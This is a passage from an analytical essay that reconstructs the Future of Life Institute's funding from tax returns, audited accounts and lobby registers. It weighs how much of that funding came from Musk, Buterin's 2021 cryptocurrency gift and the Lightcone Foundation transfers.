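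Musk may have paid in instalments. FLI spent $9.4 million from 2015 to 2018, which would have covered the $6.5 million grant round of 2015 if the researchers received their money over several years. He may also have paid some of the money through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that sends the money where the donor recommends. The charity then appears as the giver, and it could have paid the researchers directly without the money entering FLI's accounts. Musk's foundation used such funds. Its largest donation in 2016, $37.8 million, went to a provider of them, according to InfluenceWatch.

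None of these records shows how much of the pledge Musk paid, but they do limit how large his share of FLI's funding could have been. If he paid all $10 million through FLI, he supplied about 75% of its contributions from 2015 to 2020. The totals only just allow this. Open Philanthropy's grants over the period totaled $1.9 million, which would leave about $1.4 million from everyone else in six years. So Musk may well have been FLI's main donor in its early years, and a reporter who wrote "primarily funded" about that period could have been right.

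The large donations to FLI, whoever made them, had stopped by 2020. FLI raised $481,825 that year and paid its officers nothing. Open Philanthropy awarded it $176,000 for general support, equal to more than a third of the total FLI raised.

### 2021 and the word "primarily"

The Musk Foundation's tax filing shows that it gave FLI $4 million in 2021 (Alexander, 2022, *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*). This was more than eight times what FLI raised from all donors in 2020, and in an ordinary year it would have made FLI heavily dependent on Musk.

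But 2021 was also the year of Buterin's gift, in cryptocurrency that InfluenceWatch values at $665.8 million. Musk's share depends on whether one counts it:

- With Buterin's gift, FLI's contributions were $670.5 million, and Musk's $4 million was about 0.6% of them.
- Without it, about $4.7 million remains, and Musk's share was about 85%.

The value of Buterin's gift is uncertain because cryptocurrency is hard to sell in large amounts without driving down the price. FLI lost $123.6 million selling assets in 2021, and since it began the year with only $2.4 million in assets, nearly all of that loss must have come from the gift. It lost another $150.8 million on investments in 2022. Subtracting both losses would reduce Buterin's gift to about $391 million and raise Musk's share to only 1%.

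The 85% figure probably explains why Reuters wrote that the foundation "primarily funded" FLI. The €3.5 million that PC Gamer found in the EU Transparency Register is almost certainly the same gift, since $4 million was worth about that much at the end of 2021. The register entry listed the foundation as the largest donor, far ahead of the others, so it could not have included Buterin's gift at close to its full value.

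FLI's register entry for 2023 supports this explanation. InfluenceWatch reports that FLI declared an income of $624,714 in the register, though its tax return shows contributions of $4,874,714. The difference is $4,250,000, the same amount that Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 record as "non-cash contributions of investments". FLI evidently left it out of the register because it regarded the money as coming from its endowment, not from a new donor. If FLI treated Buterin's gift the same way in 2021, the register would have shown Musk's foundation as the main donor in a year when the foundation gave less than 1% of the total.

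This is an inference, since Reuters never explained its wording. If it is right, Reuters reported the list fairly, but the list was a poor guide to FLI's finances, and FLI is partly to blame for the mistake. Reuters's corrected wording, "major", is more accurate. All donors other than Buterin and the Musk Foundation gave about $700,000 combined in 2021, so the foundation was FLI's second-largest donor that year.

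If Musk paid his whole pledge through FLI, he and his foundation gave $14 million of the $684 million it received from 2014 through 2022. That is about 2%, or 77% excluding Buterin's contributions.

### Where Buterin's money went

FLI raised very little money in 2022, the last full year before the letter. Its tax return shows $21,898 in contributions, but Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) puts its total income at about $10,000, which doesn't match. FLI put the cost of its own activities at $4.4 million and said it had covered the shortfall from its endowment.

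Yet its assets fell that year from $537 million to $12 million. A reader of the annual report would not learn why. Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023, which come with a summary of income and spending, account for the drop:

| What changed in 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants to other charities | −$372.7 million |
| Investment losses | −$150.8 million |
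| FLI's programmes and management | −$6.3 million |
| Dividends, interest and donations | +$4.4 million |
| Total change in net assets | −$525.5 million |

About half of the grant money went to two new organisations with close ties to FLI. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* page, which compiles grants from tax returns, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million to establish and fund the Future of Life Foundation, and describes both as related to FLI. Kindora dates these grants to 2025, but the Lightcone date must be wrong, because FLI's grants for all of 2025 totalled $26.7 million. According to Cause IQ, the Future of Life Foundation dates from 2022 and shares FLI's address in Campbell, California.

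Lightcone's own return confirms the date. Siviq, another database of nonprofit returns, lists Lightcone's 2022 revenue as $163.3 million. That equals FLI's grant plus the $755,000 of investment income that Grantable reports for Lightcone, so Lightcone had no other significant donor that year. It ended 2022 with $147.7 million.

FLI's summary accounts don't name the charities that received the other $185 million. FLI kept control of some of the money it gave away. By 2025 its executive director sat on the boards of both Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation. Siviq quotes a note in Lightcone's 2022 return that its president and treasurer are related. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark, who are married, held those posts at FLI that year, so they may have held them at Lightcone too.

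Whether Lightcone's money is counted affects how much FLI appears to have needed Musk when it published the letter. FLI alone had $11.6 million after debts at the start of 2023, which would not have lasted a year at the rate it went on to spend. With Lightcone's money, the total was about $159 million, enough for nearly ten years at that rate. Lightcone is legally separate, and its directors could in principle have refused to pay, but they had set it up to make grants in support of the same group of organisations.

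### Contributions since 2023

FLI's accounts show contributions of $21.1 million in 2024 and $45.2 million in 2025, after two years with hardly any new donations. These totals don't necessarily mean that FLI found a rich new backer. According to an earlier version of its finances page, it received only $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024 and covered the rest of its spending from its endowment.

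Both accounts are accurate. FLI's accountants have to record a transfer from Lightcone as a contribution because Lightcone is a separate organisation, while FLI's managers think of it as a withdrawal from savings. In 2024, non-cash contributions came to $21.05 million, which leaves about $87,000 in contributions from everyone else, close to the $85,000 on the finances page.

FLI lobbies in Berlin as well as Brussels, and the German parliament's lobby register lists any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of total donations. Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2026) entry for 2024 lists only Lightcone, which gave about €20.2 million of the €20.3 million total. The later Lobbyregister entry, for 2025, shows about €38.5 million from Lightcone, which was all but some €30,000 of FLI's donations, and describes it as an unrestricted gift. In dollars, the auditors report $45,197,838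 from Lightcone and less than $37,000 from all other donors.

FLI's 2023 accounts don't list the donor of the $4.25 million in investments, but it was probably Lightcone or another organization holding Buterin's money. InfluenceWatch, citing the EU register, reports that Buterin's donation covered FLI's deficit that year.

Lightcone could have made all these payments without a new donor. Subtracting them from the $147.7 million it held at the end of 2022 leaves about $77 million. The true figure could be quite different, because this ignores Lightcone's investment returns, its other grants and any gifts it has received since. But FLI is now spending much faster than in 2023, and if nothing else came in, two more years like 2025 would use up what is left. So FLI may soon need new donors, which it did not when it wrote the letter.

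### Whether Musk gave again

The available records show no gift from the Musk Foundation to FLI after 2021. The foundation's *Form 990-PF* for 2023 lists grants to schools, disaster relief and a prize for removing carbon from the air, but none to FLI. Its *Return of Private Foundation* for 2024 also lists none to FLI. For 2022, GrantExec's *Musk Foundation* page shows only the 20 largest of 31 grants, and FLI is not among them. GrantExec labels these grants 2023, but their total matches the $160 million that Inside Philanthropy's *Elon Musk Sent Most of His Charitable Dollars in 2022* reports for 2022.

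These lists can't rule out an indirect gift. The foundation put about $36 million into donor-advised funds at Fidelity Charitable in 2022, $25 million in 2023 and $35 million in 2024, and its returns don't show where the money went next. Musk could also have given in his own name.

FLI's books are more useful here, because a gift to FLI would appear in them whatever route it took. In 2022, all its donors gave a total of $21,898. From 2022 to 2025, they gave about $770,000, excluding transfers that came or probably came from Lightcone. Even if Musk had secretly given all of it, it would have paid for only a small part of FLI's work. Most of the money was a single $600,000 gift in 2023 from an individual whom InfluenceWatch does not name. InfluenceWatch mentions the Musk Foundation as a past funder, so it would probably have mentioned Musk if he had been the donor.

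### Buterin's statement about his gift

Buterin gave FLI about 166 times as much as the Musk Foundation did in 2021, so he should have had far more control than Musk if large gifts gave donors control. On 13 March 2026 he publicly denied having any. He complained that posts about his donation were "connecting me to various policy actions that they take", and said he wanted to explain his relationship with FLI and where they agreed and differed. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reports that he said he did not take part in FLI's decisions and that his gift did not mean he endorsed all its policies.

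Buterin had a reason to distance himself from FLI, since people were blaming him for its politics. But his account agrees with FLI's, and a donor who controlled an institute would be unlikely to complain publicly about its positions. His account is good evidence that someone can provide nearly all of FLI's money without directing the institute.

Buterin's gift is weaker evidence about Musk, because it was a single enormous, unconditional donation that left Buterin with nothing to withhold. A donor who gives less but might give more can have greater influence, because the recipient has a reason to keep him happy. Musk was closer to that position in 2023. Alexander's article, published three months before the letter, lists him as an adviser to FLI, but the accounts can't show whether anyone there asked for his advice.

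### Gratitude and the hope of more

FLI didn't need Musk's money in March 2023, but it could still have felt indebted to him for funding its first grant programme. It has honoured Buterin more visibly, by naming its fellowships for AI safety researchers after him. Such gratitude might make people reluctant to criticise a donor or quick to invite him to sign a letter, and tax returns wouldn't show it.

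FLI could also have hoped for more money from the Musk Foundation, which had supported it before. The foundation had $9.4 billion at the end of 2021, and US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. Inside Philanthropy reports that by the end of 2022 the foundation had fallen $234 million behind on these payouts. It therefore had to give away a great deal of money when FLI published the letter.

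However, FLI raised only a trivial amount in 2022 and described its fundraising that year as limited, which is unusual for an institute courting a billionaire. FLI also recorded no sizable gift from Musk afterward, but that only shows that anyone at FLI who hoped for one was disappointed.
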